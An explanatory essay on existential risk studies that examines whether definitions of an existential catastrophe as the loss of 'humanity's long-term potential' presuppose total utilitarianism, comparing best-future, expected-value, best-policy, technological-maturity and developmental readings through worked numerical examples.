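# Does "humanity's long-term potential" presuppose total utilitarian values?

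## What does "humanity's long-term potential" mean, and what is the dispute about it?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by permanently confining the survivors and their descendants to a much worse future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Researchers most often name nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence as sources of this risk. The terms belong to existential risk studies, a small academic field that took shape in the early 2000s. Its members try to identify such events, trace their possible causes and find ways to prevent them.

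"Potential" is the least settled word in the definition. To say that an event has destroyed humanity's potential, one needs some idea of what humanity had the potential for, and a Benedictine monk and an engineer who hopes to settle Mars will describe that differently. Defenders of the definition think it should leave this open so that people with very different ethics can use it. Critics reply that the field's founders gave the word a specific meaning from the start, based on total utilitarianism and a belief in radical technological progress.

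### Four definitions

The concept dates from March 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humankind) and how badly. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm either kills them or permanently cripples them and radically reduces "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom's examples of terminal harm are death, severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison for a single person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a people. Existential risks are terminal risks for humankind as a whole. Bostrom defines them as risks where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

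In the prison example, a prisoner serving life is alive, and may even be comfortable, but he has lost the future he could have had. Earlier writers had mostly worried about particular threats, and about extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom grouped all of these under one heading and identified the loss of potential as what they have in common. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, date its beginning to Bostrom's paper for roughly this reason.

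Bostrom also defined the class narrowly. It excludes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity could eventually recover from either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and gives events of enormous suffering a lower rank. Bostrom intended that lower rank. He called such events horrible but classed them as endurable, because his classification depends on whether the loss is permanent rather than on how many people die.

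Bostrom revised the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), so that an existential risk is one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) why a word like "premature" is useful. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an ending as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide decisions. The addition of "desirable" matters more for the present dispute. "Potential" alone could include a potential for cruelty. With "desirable" added, nobody can apply the definition without first judging which futures are good, and the definition does not include that judgement.

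Two years later Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, raised a problem with this version in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the concept leaves out exactly the sort of event that people use it to talk about. If it does count and humanity later escapes, then the loss was not permanent and the takeover was wrongly classified. They argued that this problem arises because potential comes in degrees, and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

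Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and the probability of a free future before the takeover was 80 per cent. The expected value was then 80. If the regime leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value falls to 1. The takeover counts as a catastrophe because it removes nearly all the expected value, even if people later escape. If escape later becomes impossible, that is a second catastrophe.

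All of this depends on what "value" means. Cotton-Barratt and Ord said explicitly that it refers to "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they took Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development" to have served the same purpose. They were plainly claiming neutrality, since this definition invites readers to put in their own values, though it doesn't specify who "we" are.

Toby Ord gives the shortest of the four definitions in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens it. He went back to using potential instead of expected value. He also dropped the separate mention of extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves regards Ord's definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's from 2013.

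*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, collects passages showing that Ord left two things open on purpose. The first is how much potential must be lost. Ord says destruction need not be total, only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and he sets no exact threshold. The second is how the set of possible futures determines our potential, which Ord made a "deliberate choice" not to define. Potential could be the value of the best future still open, for instance, or an average weighted by probability, and these measures can lead to different judgements of the same event.

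### Whose potential, and which catastrophes

"Humanity" in these definitions is broader than *Homo sapiens*. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's explanation that he uses the word because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants the term to include them. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" has much the same scope.

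Greaves argues for the broad reading because she thinks the species boundary does not matter in itself. If humans slowly evolved into what biologists would class as a new species, that alone would be no cause for alarm. Even replacement by artificial beings need not be a catastrophe, she thinks, provided that the successors have the traits that made humans matter, which she takes to be intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. By contrast, Ord's own examples of catastrophe include a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Judging whether humanity has survived therefore requires asking what any successors are like and whether their lives have value, not just whether humans still exist.

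Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds according to what becomes permanent.

Extinction is a world without humans. An asteroid large enough to wipe out intelligent life would bring it about.

In an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but advanced technological civilisation never comes back. Greaves gives the example of an all-out nuclear war or a pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level.

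Unrecoverable dystopia is a world where civilisation is intact but permanently in a terrible form, "with little or no value". The standard example is a global dictatorship with surveillance that makes successful rebellion impossible. Ord's category also includes worlds that their inhabitants might want. Convergence Analysis quotes him on a world that makes a single fundamentalist religion permanent, and on one that forever fails to recognise some grave injustice. He also considers an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which would be a catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the long-term result may be disastrous.

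Almost everyone will agree about the surveillance state, but agreement is much less likely on the other cases. A believer might regard the permanent triumph of the true religion as the fulfilment of human potential. Someone who thinks that people already have the means to live well will not see why an end to technical progress belongs on a list with extinction. Ord's comparison with the uneducated child only works for readers who already accept that humanity is still in its childhood.

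### The ethical views involved

Another example from Greaves helps introduce the theories behind the dispute. Extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support at any one time, but humanity lasts as long as it otherwise would have. Suppose also that the people who do live are as well off as people would otherwise have been. Has anything terrible happened, apart from the suffering during the decline?

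A totalist will say yes. Totalism is an axiology, that is, a theory of which states of affairs are better than others. According to totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second person's, and so on through all n people, past, present and future. The sum rises if lives get better or if more lives worth living are added. If the planet supports one billion people at a time where it could have supported ten billion, at the same level of welfare and for the same length of time, nine tenths of the future's value is lost. Beard and Torres report that the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could still come to exist if humanity lasts another ten million years on Earth. For a totalist who expects those lives to be good, extinction would be far worse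 than any disaster in history.

Total utilitarianism combines totalism with the claim that the right act is the one that maximises the sum. People can accept totalism without accepting that claim. They may think that a world with more happy people is a better world, and also that nobody may kill an innocent person to bring it about. Critics usually speak of total utilitarianism, so the difference is easy to miss. But a definition of catastrophe concerns how bad events are rather than how people should act, so if it has a hidden utilitarian element, that element is most likely totalism.

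Person-affecting views are the best-known alternative. On these views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted by Beard and Torres, wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Extinction would still be dreadful for those who died in it, but Sagan's 500 trillion future people would lose nothing, since they would never exist. Greaves says it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies about how bad extinction would be.

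Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that this is the dominant priority in the most important decisions. Many arguments for longtermism rely on the size of the future, so critics suspect that it needs totalism. Greaves and MacAskill deny this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), claiming to derive the strong form from a much broader set of moral and empirical views.

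Transhumanism is the view that exploring ways of living that present human biology doesn't allow is valuable, such as living far longer, being much more intelligent or having a larger capacity for pleasure. It concerns the quality of future lives more than their number, and one could hold it without being a utilitarian. Beard and Torres name totalist utilitarianism and transhumanism as the two normative views on which Bostrom built his early work.

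### The dispute

The case for neutrality starts from the wording, since each reader can interpret "desirable", "value" and "potential" according to their own values. The concept can still be meaningful, because people can agree that permanent tyranny would ruin humanity's prospects without sharing a picture of the ideal future, just as doctors can agree that a coma has ruined a patient's prospects without agreeing on how the patient ought to have lived. Greaves adds that the concept is useful even to people who doubt that extinction would be so bad, such as those who hold a person-affecting view or give far more weight to suffering than to happiness. They too are likely to want a word for events such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. Totalism is also not the only reason to think extinction enormously bad, since some philosophers have reached similar conclusions from premises that don't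 involve adding up welfare.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known statement of the opposing case, and it came from inside the field, at the Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition has never really left open what counts as potential, because Bostrom measured failure against technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, this would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this equivalence hard to accept, and they attribute it to what they call the techno-utopian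 approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They acknowledge that not every author in the field holds all three views, but they claim that the most widely read texts share much of the outlook and that later, more abstract definitions are very similar to Bostrom's.

They also object on procedural grounds. Because the fate of humanity concerns everybody, they think it is undemocratic to tie its study to the beliefs of a small, powerful and unrepresentative group.

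So the dispute concerns both what the definition assumes about the value of possible futures and who was entitled to set it. Answering one question does not settle the other. As Cremer and Kemp themselves point out, a view is not false just because few people hold it. A definition might be free of contested values and still lack the authority to guide what governments do in everyone's name. A legislature or a citizens' assembly, however, can adopt an openly contested goal and give it an authority that no group of philosophers could.

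Scholars can coin terms without anyone's permission. The question of who is entitled to define "existential risk" comes up mainly because the term has influence outside philosophy journals. Cremer and Kemp report that the field's ideas appear in reports by the UN Secretary-General that set out a vision for the organisation, and that the field's institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors.

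## What could "potential" be measuring?

The totalitarian takeover that Cotton-Barratt and Ord used against Bostrom's definition is a good test for any account of potential, because a concept of existential catastrophe that excluded such takeovers would be of little use to people who worry about them. Greaves has a similar case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which the regime's structure and technology will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it.

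As before, a free future is worth 100, life under the regime and extinction are both worth 0, and the takeover cuts the chance of a free future from 80 per cent to 1 per cent. The 1 per cent comes from Greaves, and the other numbers are invented.

### The set of futures still open

Ord often describes potential in terms of what remains possible. In a 2019 talk, he described extinction as the loss of every possibility except one, a world without human flourishing, and permanent collapse as the narrowing of a vast realm of futures to a few meagre options. Taken literally, this makes potential the set of futures that humanity can still reach. Listing those futures doesn't require ranking them or estimating how likely they are, so this reading doesn't presuppose totalism or any other axiology.

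A bare list of possible futures is hard to use, though, because futures don't come in natural units that one could count. If a dictator might adopt any of a million anthems, a million futures are open, but we wouldn't call that a wide range. Calling a range of futures narrow requires a view about which differences between them matter.

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of *The Precipice*, Maheshwari points out that the possible futures also include genocides, wars and many years of mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it rules out every possible future, then it is bad partly because it prevents these, which is an odd thing to believe. She suggests either counting only the good futures, whatever "good" turns out to mean, or saying that extinction is bad because it prevents a future that fulfils humanity's positive potential. Both repairs require a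 value judgement, although the first requires only dividing futures into good ones and the rest.

Ord's book fits the repaired version better than the literal one. Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", so the quality of the remaining futures matters as well as their number.

Neither version gives the right answer about the dictatorship. The takeover rules out all futures in which it never happened, but every event does that. Free futures, including good ones, are still possible afterwards, so it is hard to see how the takeover has reduced humanity's potential on this reading.

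### The value of the best future still open

One simple way to measure humanity's potential is by the value of the best future it can still reach, much as a runner's potential might be the fastest time she could ever run. Greaves traces this reading to a note in *The Precipice* (page 301, note 4).

If potential is the value of humanity's best possible future, it can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday presumably cannot become possible today. In Greaves's example, someone who stays home from a party may lose forever the chance of a life with the soulmate he would have met there. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers the value of humanity's best possible future.

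This reading needs a ranking to identify the best future, and some measure of how much better one future is than another. A ranking alone can show that the best future still available is worse than the best one available before, but not whether the drop is drastic. The ranking doesn't have to be the totalist one, which puts an enormous happy population at the top. It could also be a Benedictine monk's, which puts something else there.

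Still, it is easy to assume a particular ranking without noticing. Ord considers whether humanity should hurry to develop intergalactic travel, since the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year. He answers that we lose only about one part in five billion of them a year, and that this relative reduction in our potential is what matters. Treating a share of the galaxies as an equal share of potential assumes that value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies within reach. Totalists who expect people to fill each galaxy with good lives will accept that. But if a just and beautiful civilisation is no better for being repeated elsewhere, the loss is even smaller, perhaps zero. Ord's advice against haste holds on either view, because the loss is tiny on both.

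Greaves rejects the best-future reading for two reasons. One is that perhaps no event ever makes a future strictly impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it down to the last atom. If so, the best future always remains possible and potential never falls. Greaves argues that dismissing such an event as not a "live" possibility means relying on its low probability, and anyone who does that might as well build probability into the measure.

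The other reason is that, on the best-future reading, the dictatorship costs humanity none of its potential, even though its prospects are now terrible. The best reachable future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because people might still overthrow the regime. Their chance of doing so is one per cent, which is far too large to dismiss as one might dismiss a quantum fluctuation.

### Expected value

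The expected value of the future, by contrast, falls from 80 to 1. Greaves infers from cases like this that an event can be a catastrophe simply because it shifts a great deal of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. A measure of potential therefore has to account for how likely the futures are as well as which ones are possible, and expected value is the standard way to do this. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value, and that the official definition of existential catastrophe would be less confusing if it used expected value and dropped the word "potential".

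She makes "a large fraction of expected value" precise by comparing the event with extinction. Let E(V) be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(V | C) its expected value given the event in question, and E(V | X) its expected value if humanity were to go extinct at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where α is a large fraction. Greaves thinks 90 per cent and 50 per cent are both reasonable choices. In the dictatorship case the left side is 80 − 1 = 79. With α at 90 per cent the right side is 0.9 × (80 − 0) = 72, so the takeover qualifies. The comparison with extinction also means that nobody has to find an absolute zero of value. If one added 1,000 to the value of every outcome, both differences would stay the same.

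Unlike the best-future reading, expected value requires probabilities and cardinal values, which are numbers that show how much better one future is than another. A ranking isn't enough. Suppose everyone ranks a third future, in which people are free but civilisation stagnates, between freedom with progress and dictatorship. On a scale where dictatorship is worth 0 and freedom with progress is worth 100, stagnation could be worth 90 or 10 without changing the ranking. Stagnation for certain is better than an even chance of the other two futures if it is worth 90, but worse if it is worth 10.

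A totalist gets cardinal values by adding up welfare, but there are other ways. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's history as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future:

V = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average height and τ (tau) is how long humanity lasts. The method works for any theory that treats value as roughly quantitative and assigns each portion of it to a particular time. Value might include art, knowledge or the environment, and inequality might reduce it. Ord lists several population theories that fit besides the total view, including some person-affecting views and a view on which each extra person living at a given time adds less value than the one before. He also names some that don't, such as the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives.

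So the numbers assigned to futures do not have to be totalist. But Ord's curve adds up value over time, so a future that lasts a thousand times as long is a thousand times as valuable, other things being equal. Someone who thinks that a civilisation, like a novel, doesn't improve in proportion to its length cannot use the curve, but could still use expected value, which requires only a number for each future as a whole. This doesn't settle whether the definition gives sensible results under other axiologies.

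The distances between the values assigned to futures also affect which losses count as existential catastrophes. Suppose an event permanently confines humanity to a tolerable future worth 40, when the expected value had been 100. That 60 per cent loss is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if α is 90 per cent. Losses of this kind are one reason to doubt that avoiding catastrophe is all that matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. It holds that, even for strong longtermists, many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value. One question this raises is how good the best possible futures would be.

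Expected value is less like potential in the ordinary sense than Greaves's conclusion suggests. One difference is that expected value depends on somebody's probabilities. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has made itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. A resistance movement forms, and humanity keeps hoping to overthrow the regime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the public reasonably puts the chance of liberation at 30 per cent and then discovers the truth. On the public's evidence, the expected value drops from 30 to 0, which would make the discovery an existential catastrophe. But the discovery only informs people of a loss that happened when the regime seized power.

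Greaves prefers to solve this by asking how likely liberation would be if people were to find the evidence, holding earlier events fixed, instead of how likely it is given that they have found it. This is called counterfactual imaging. Finding evidence doesn't cause a regime to become permanent, so the answer stays at 30 per cent and the discovery causes no loss. The alternative is to use objective chances, such as the chance of a revolution that a good theory of politics might give, whether or not anybody knew it. She finds this reasonable too, but complicated, because one would have to say which level of theory supplies the chances.

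Another of Greaves's examples shows more clearly that expected value and potential differ. In this century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in unrelieved torment, more than the expected number who will live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life after 2200 is normal. If there are enough victims, this lowers expected value as much as extinction would. Yet humanity's prospects from 2200 on are unchanged, so it seems wrong to say that it has lost its potential. Greaves thinks it may be desirable to exclude such cases, so her preferred definition refers to the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition matches talk of potential much better, but it means that potential isn't simply expected value, because potential concerns only what lies ahead.

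### Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can

A gifted student who will almost certainly never open a book has low expected achievements, but her teachers will still say she has great potential. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. If potential is expected value, most of that distinction disappears, because the expected value has already fallen once humanity is nearly certain to waste its opportunities.

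One can restore the distinction by defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Ord considers this best-policy reading in the same note as the best-future reading, and some of his other statements also suggest it. Convergence Analysis quotes a passage in which he ties potential to what the combined efforts of "each and every human" could accomplish. In his 2019 talk, he described potential as what we could achieve if we get through the present dangers and keep striving for a better world.

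This reading requires everything that expected value requires, plus an account of which policies are open to humanity and which of them would be best. A totalist will say that the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of welfare. Someone who thinks people must never do certain things, even for a better future, can exclude policies that involve them.

Greaves objects that this reading excludes the cases that worry people. Many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to act well in them. In the dictatorship example, suppose that before the takeover the chance of a free future would be 99 per cent if everybody acted as well as possible. After the takeover, the dictator, his ministers and his guards are still part of humanity. If they too acted as well as possible, they would open the prisons and give up power, and the chance of a free future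 would again be about 99 per cent, so on the best-policy reading the takeover doesn't reduce humanity's potential.

A defender could answer that "humanity" should mean only the people under the regime. Even if they acted perfectly, they might have no more than a 2 per cent chance of escape, in which case potential does fall. But this means deciding who counts as the agent and who counts as an obstacle, which Ord's phrase "each and every human" rules out. Maheshwari has a related doubt about Ord's habit of treating humanity as one agent. Philosophers usually think that a group is an agent only if it has some way of making decisions as a group, which humanity currently seems to lack. She thinks it may be more sensible to ask whether humanity has the potential to *become* an agent. If it isn't one yet, nobody is in a position to choose "the best that humanity can do".

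### Technological maturity

All the measures so far leave open which values to use. Cremer and Kemp think the field has filled that gap with technology. Bostrom's classes of catastrophe partly support this view, since one of the classes is "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below technological maturity. This suggests a reading on which humanity fulfils its potential by reaching technological maturity and loses it when maturity is permanently out of reach.

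Cremer and Kemp attribute to the techno-utopian approach the belief that failing to reach maturity and being unable to reach it would each be an existential catastrophe. The difference matters for a civilisation that could develop every feasible technology but freely decides not to. It has suffered a catastrophe if the test is reaching maturity, but not if being able to reach it is enough, so long as it keeps the option open.

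In principle, this reading needs no values. Physicists and engineers would estimate the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, and the remaining question would be whether humanity can reach it. Cremer and Kemp write that the approach defines a maximally developed future in terms of utilitarian value. Bostrom's term refers only to productivity and control, so their criticism must be aimed at the further claim that maturity is worth having. That claim needs a reason. A totalist can say that higher productivity would support more good lives, and a transhumanist can say that only advanced technology makes new ways of living possible. A scientist who cares mainly about knowledge might want maturity for the experiments it would allow.

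The dictatorship shows that no one could accept this reading without such a reason. Greaves's regime has advanced technology, and nothing prevents it from developing more. It might reach maturity sooner than a free society that stopped to argue about the risks. If potential were just maturity, the takeover could leave potential intact or increase it. Anyone who considers permanent tyranny a catastrophe must therefore care about something besides maturity, such as what people do with their technology and how they live. Maturity is at most a means to that, or a rough sign of how much of it is achievable.

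### Growing up

Potential can also mean a being's capacity to grow into what beings of its kind can become. An acorn has the potential to become an oak, and a child has the potential to become an adult who can read, love and govern herself. Ord uses the language of growth in the opening paragraph of *The Precipice*, where he describes present-day humanity as in its "earliest infancy" with a vast adulthood ahead.

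The developmental reading requires an account of human nature, or of the nature of civilisation, that describes what it is to be fully grown, but it doesn't require a sum of welfare. An oak doesn't fulfil its potential better if there are more oaks, and a humanity of one billion people could be as mature as one of a trillion. Of the readings on which potential depends on a view of what is good, this one is the furthest from totalism.

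It is hard to know what full growth would be for humanity. We know what acorns become because we have seen many oaks, but nobody has seen a civilisation grow up. Maheshwari reports that the philosopher James Lenman doubts both that human history has a goal it would be tragic to miss and that a species has stages of life. We are living in humanity's childhood if it lasts another million years, but in its old age if it ends tomorrow. We can say that a person who dies at ten died young because we know how long other people live, but we have no other humanity to compare with ours.

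Maheshwari imagines Ord replying that humanity does have a goal, to achieve its full potential, and that it is very young on a geological timescale. The first half of this reply is circular as an explanation of what potential means. The second half depends on the choice of timescale. Ord gives the age of our species as about 300,000 years and the lifespan of a typical species as roughly a million. If we scale that lifespan to a human life of eighty years, humanity is twenty-four. If we instead use the roughly one billion years that the Earth will stay habitable, humanity is about nine days old. So humanity counts as an infant only if one already thinks it ought to last about as long as the Earth stays habitable, or longer.

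Maheshwari also considers the possibility that humanity has a final stage in which it fulfils its potential. Extinction after that stage might be regrettable without being morally bad. It is unclear how anyone could tell that the stage had arrived, or how we know that it hasn't already.

On the developmental reading, whether humanity loses its potential under a dictatorship depends on what counts as potential. If potential is an inner capacity, a healthy child locked in a cellar still has the potential to become a scholar, at least until the deprivation damages her mind, and humanity under a dictatorship keeps its potential for as long as people remain capable of freedom. If potential includes a real opportunity to grow, both the child and humanity have lost most of it. Bostrom's original comparison with a prisoner serving a life sentence favours the second version, since the prisoner's abilities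 may be undamaged. But how much opportunity remains depends on probabilities, so a defender of this version needs much of what the expected-value reading needs.

### Why Ord left the choice open

Ord deliberately declines to say how the set of possible futures determines potential. In a note, he considers both the best-future and the best-policy readings and settles on neither. His book's argument doesn't require a choice because, barring freak events such as a quantum fluctuation, extinction leaves no flourishing future to reach, whether one looks at the best case, the average or what humanity could do at its best.

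A precise formula with probabilities and cardinal values might also have put off some of Ord's readers. When someone asked him after his 2019 talk whether he was trying to appeal to everyone, he said he had looked for ways in which people "from different backgrounds and traditions" could find the central idea compelling, though only ways that he found compelling himself.

However, Ord left less open than the note suggests. Convergence Analysis quotes a passage in which he counts potential as destroyed even where "some remote chance of recovery" remains. That covers the dictatorship with its 1 per cent chance of escape. It also rules out the simple best-future reading, since the best future is still possible if there is a remote chance of recovery. The passage is also a problem for the best-policy reading if that reading assumes that even the dictator will act well. Ord's verdicts on cases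 therefore favour some measure that accounts for how likely the good futures are, though he does not commit to one.

In the note, Ord also leaves open only how to get from a set of futures to an amount of potential, which is a separate question from which futures are good. A convinced totalist could be unsure whether to measure potential by the best future or by expected value. It is also possible to choose expected value without saying what is valuable, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did in 2015. So the fact that Ord didn't choose a measure is not, by itself, evidence that he was neutral about values.

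### Which readings could be purely descriptive?

Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, such as "good", "desirable" or "value". The best-future, expected-value and best-policy readings all fail this test because each requires a judgement about value. The set of open futures and the attainment of technological maturity could both pass it. The developmental reading might pass if a biologist or a historian could describe full growth without approving of it. But Ord's "extraordinary adulthood" is plainly meant as praise, and an account of growth that left out whether the adult is better off than the child would give nobody a reason to protect that growth.

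Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a descriptive definition has some attractions. Scientists in some fields discourage explicit talk of value, and might discuss existential risk more readily without it. Also, people who disagree about values will disagree about which events are existential catastrophes if the definition is evaluative, whereas with a descriptive one they can agree on the list of events and will disagree about how bad those events are. Greaves is not convinced by either point, and sees no clear advantage in moving the disagreement. She also notes that the only purely descriptive definitions anyone has proposed define existential catastrophe in terms of premature extinction, which leaves out the permanent dictatorship.

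A descriptive definition isn't necessarily more neutral, either. Greaves explains that people usually start from an evaluative idea, such as a great loss of value, and replace it with a description that they believe picks out the important cases. Their choice of description depends on their beliefs about what is valuable and how the world works, so people with other beliefs may find that it picks out the wrong cases. In the maturity reading, for example, "close to the highest feasible control over nature" contains no evaluative word, and an engineer could in principle check whether a civilisation had reached that level. A totalist who expects productivity to bring vast numbers of good lives may regard it as a fair substitute for value. The Benedictine monk has no such reason to accept it, but he could use the word "desirable" in Bostrom's 2013 definition without giving up any of his beliefs.

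## Does the definition still work if total utilitarianism is false?

People mean different things when they say that the definition presupposes totalism. Some mean that anyone who accepts the definition but rejects totalism contradicts themselves. Others mean that people with other values can use the definition consistently, but that it picks out the right events only if something like totalism is true. The claim can also mean that existential risk deserves the priority its researchers give it only if totalism is true, or that researchers in fact apply the definition with totalist values, whatever its wording allows.

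Defenders mostly answer the charge that the definition entails total utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt and Ord did so by letting "value" stand for whatever we care about. Cremer and Kemp largely grant them the point, finding a particular moral view built into Bostrom's definition but describing the later ones as "value-agnostic", at least in theory. Their main complaint is that using abstract definitions can hide a researcher's values, sometimes even from the researcher. They see one advantage in Bostrom being open about his transhumanism, because readers can tell what they would be rejecting. Whether they are right that values are being hidden depends on what people in the field have written about the future, and can't be settled by analysing the definitions' wording.

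### Importance

The philosopher Kieran Setiya makes the charge about importance by comparing world peace, the death of 99 per cent of the world's population, and human extinction. Many people would see a bigger gap between the first two than between the last two. Longtermists think the second gap is bigger, because humanity could recover from losing 99 per cent of its members, whereas extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. Setiya replies that this reasoning fails if we should be neutral about extra lives, that is, if adding a person with a good life makes a world neither better nor worse.

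In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) doubts that neutrality does much to help us avoid longtermism. We can write a world as a list of people's welfare levels, with a dash for someone who never exists. Neutrality seems to make (2, 3, –) exactly as good as both (2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5). But then those last two would be equally good, which they can't be, since the third person is better off in (2, 3, 5) and nobody is worse off. Following John Broome, Steele takes neutrality to mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

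This version of neutrality comes uncomfortably close to allowing what Setiya hoped neutrality would rule out. In (3, 3, 3), the second person is worse off than in (3, 4, –), but a third person exists. The world (3, 3, 3) is plausibly better than (3, 4, 1), because it has more welfare and is more equal. By neutrality, (3, 4, 1) is not worse than (3, 4, –). So (3, 3, 3) can't be worse than (3, 4, –) either, despite the second person's loss. Steele concludes that, on versions of neutrality like this, enough extra lives can offset any loss to people alive now, in the sense that the result is not worse overall.

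Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also thinks that rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds creates severe theoretical problems, and that critics would do better to dispute its empirical claims. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* points out that the argument for longtermism doesn't need trillions of simulated people, because it works even if humanity never leaves Earth. But this doesn't show that the argument works for someone who won't add up lives at all. Cremer and Kemp think the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is weak so far. They accept that many moral theories give us reasons to care about the future, but deny that those reasons all lead to the same practical conclusions.

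None of this shows what the definition presupposes, because two people can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and still disagree about whether preventing them is more urgent than preventing the next pandemic. Entailment and fit do depend on the definition, and Greaves's version is precise enough to test.

### Testing the formula with different values

Her condition is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

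E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)]

That is, the loss must exceed a large fraction, α, of what immediate, painless extinction (X) would cost in expected value.

The definition leaves V open, so users can supply their own theory of value. Greaves writes that the non-extinction cases that concern researchers are "generally" ones in which total welfare is massively reduced. A critic could fairly cite this as evidence about how researchers use the term, but Greaves explains in a note that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also count.

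The choice of V can change whether an event meets the definition. In a fanciful example, a war fought entirely between satellites kills nobody but leaves so much debris in orbit that no one can ever leave Earth again. Before the war, humanity was equally likely to expand into space or to remain on an Earth-bound plateau, where people live decently until the planet becomes uninhabitable. After the war, the plateau is certain. In this example, α is 0.8.

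Suppose a totalist values expansion at 1,000,000, the plateau at 1,000 and extinction at 0. The expected value before the war was the average of the first two, 500,500, and afterwards it is 1,000. The loss is 499,500, or 99.8 per cent of the gap between the earlier prospects and extinction, so the war was an existential catastrophe. Suppose someone else thinks that extra scale adds little once a civilisation is large and flourishing, and values expansion at 100 and the plateau at 90. For them, the expected value falls from 95 to 90, a loss of about 5 per cent, which is far below the threshold.

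These numbers are invented, and the calculations are not Greaves's. The table adds two cases and sets the value of extinction at 0 throughout. Units differ between rows, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| Values and expectations | Expansion | Plateau | Chance of expansion before the war | Share of the gap lost | Catastrophe if α = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalist | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 99.8% | Yes |
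| Extra scale adds little | 100 | 90 | 50% | 5.3% | No |
| Totalist who thinks expansion very unlikely | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% | No |
| Values knowledge, not numbers of people | 100 | 10 | 50% | 81.8% | Yes |

The totalist in the third row thinks an expanding future would be a thousand times better than the plateau, but never expected it to happen, so the war takes away little expected value. The person in the fourth row doesn't care how many people there are, but she thinks a civilisation stuck on one planet would learn only a tenth of what it otherwise could, so for her the war is a catastrophe. Whether someone calls a permanent plateau an existential catastrophe therefore doesn't reliably show whether they are a totalist.

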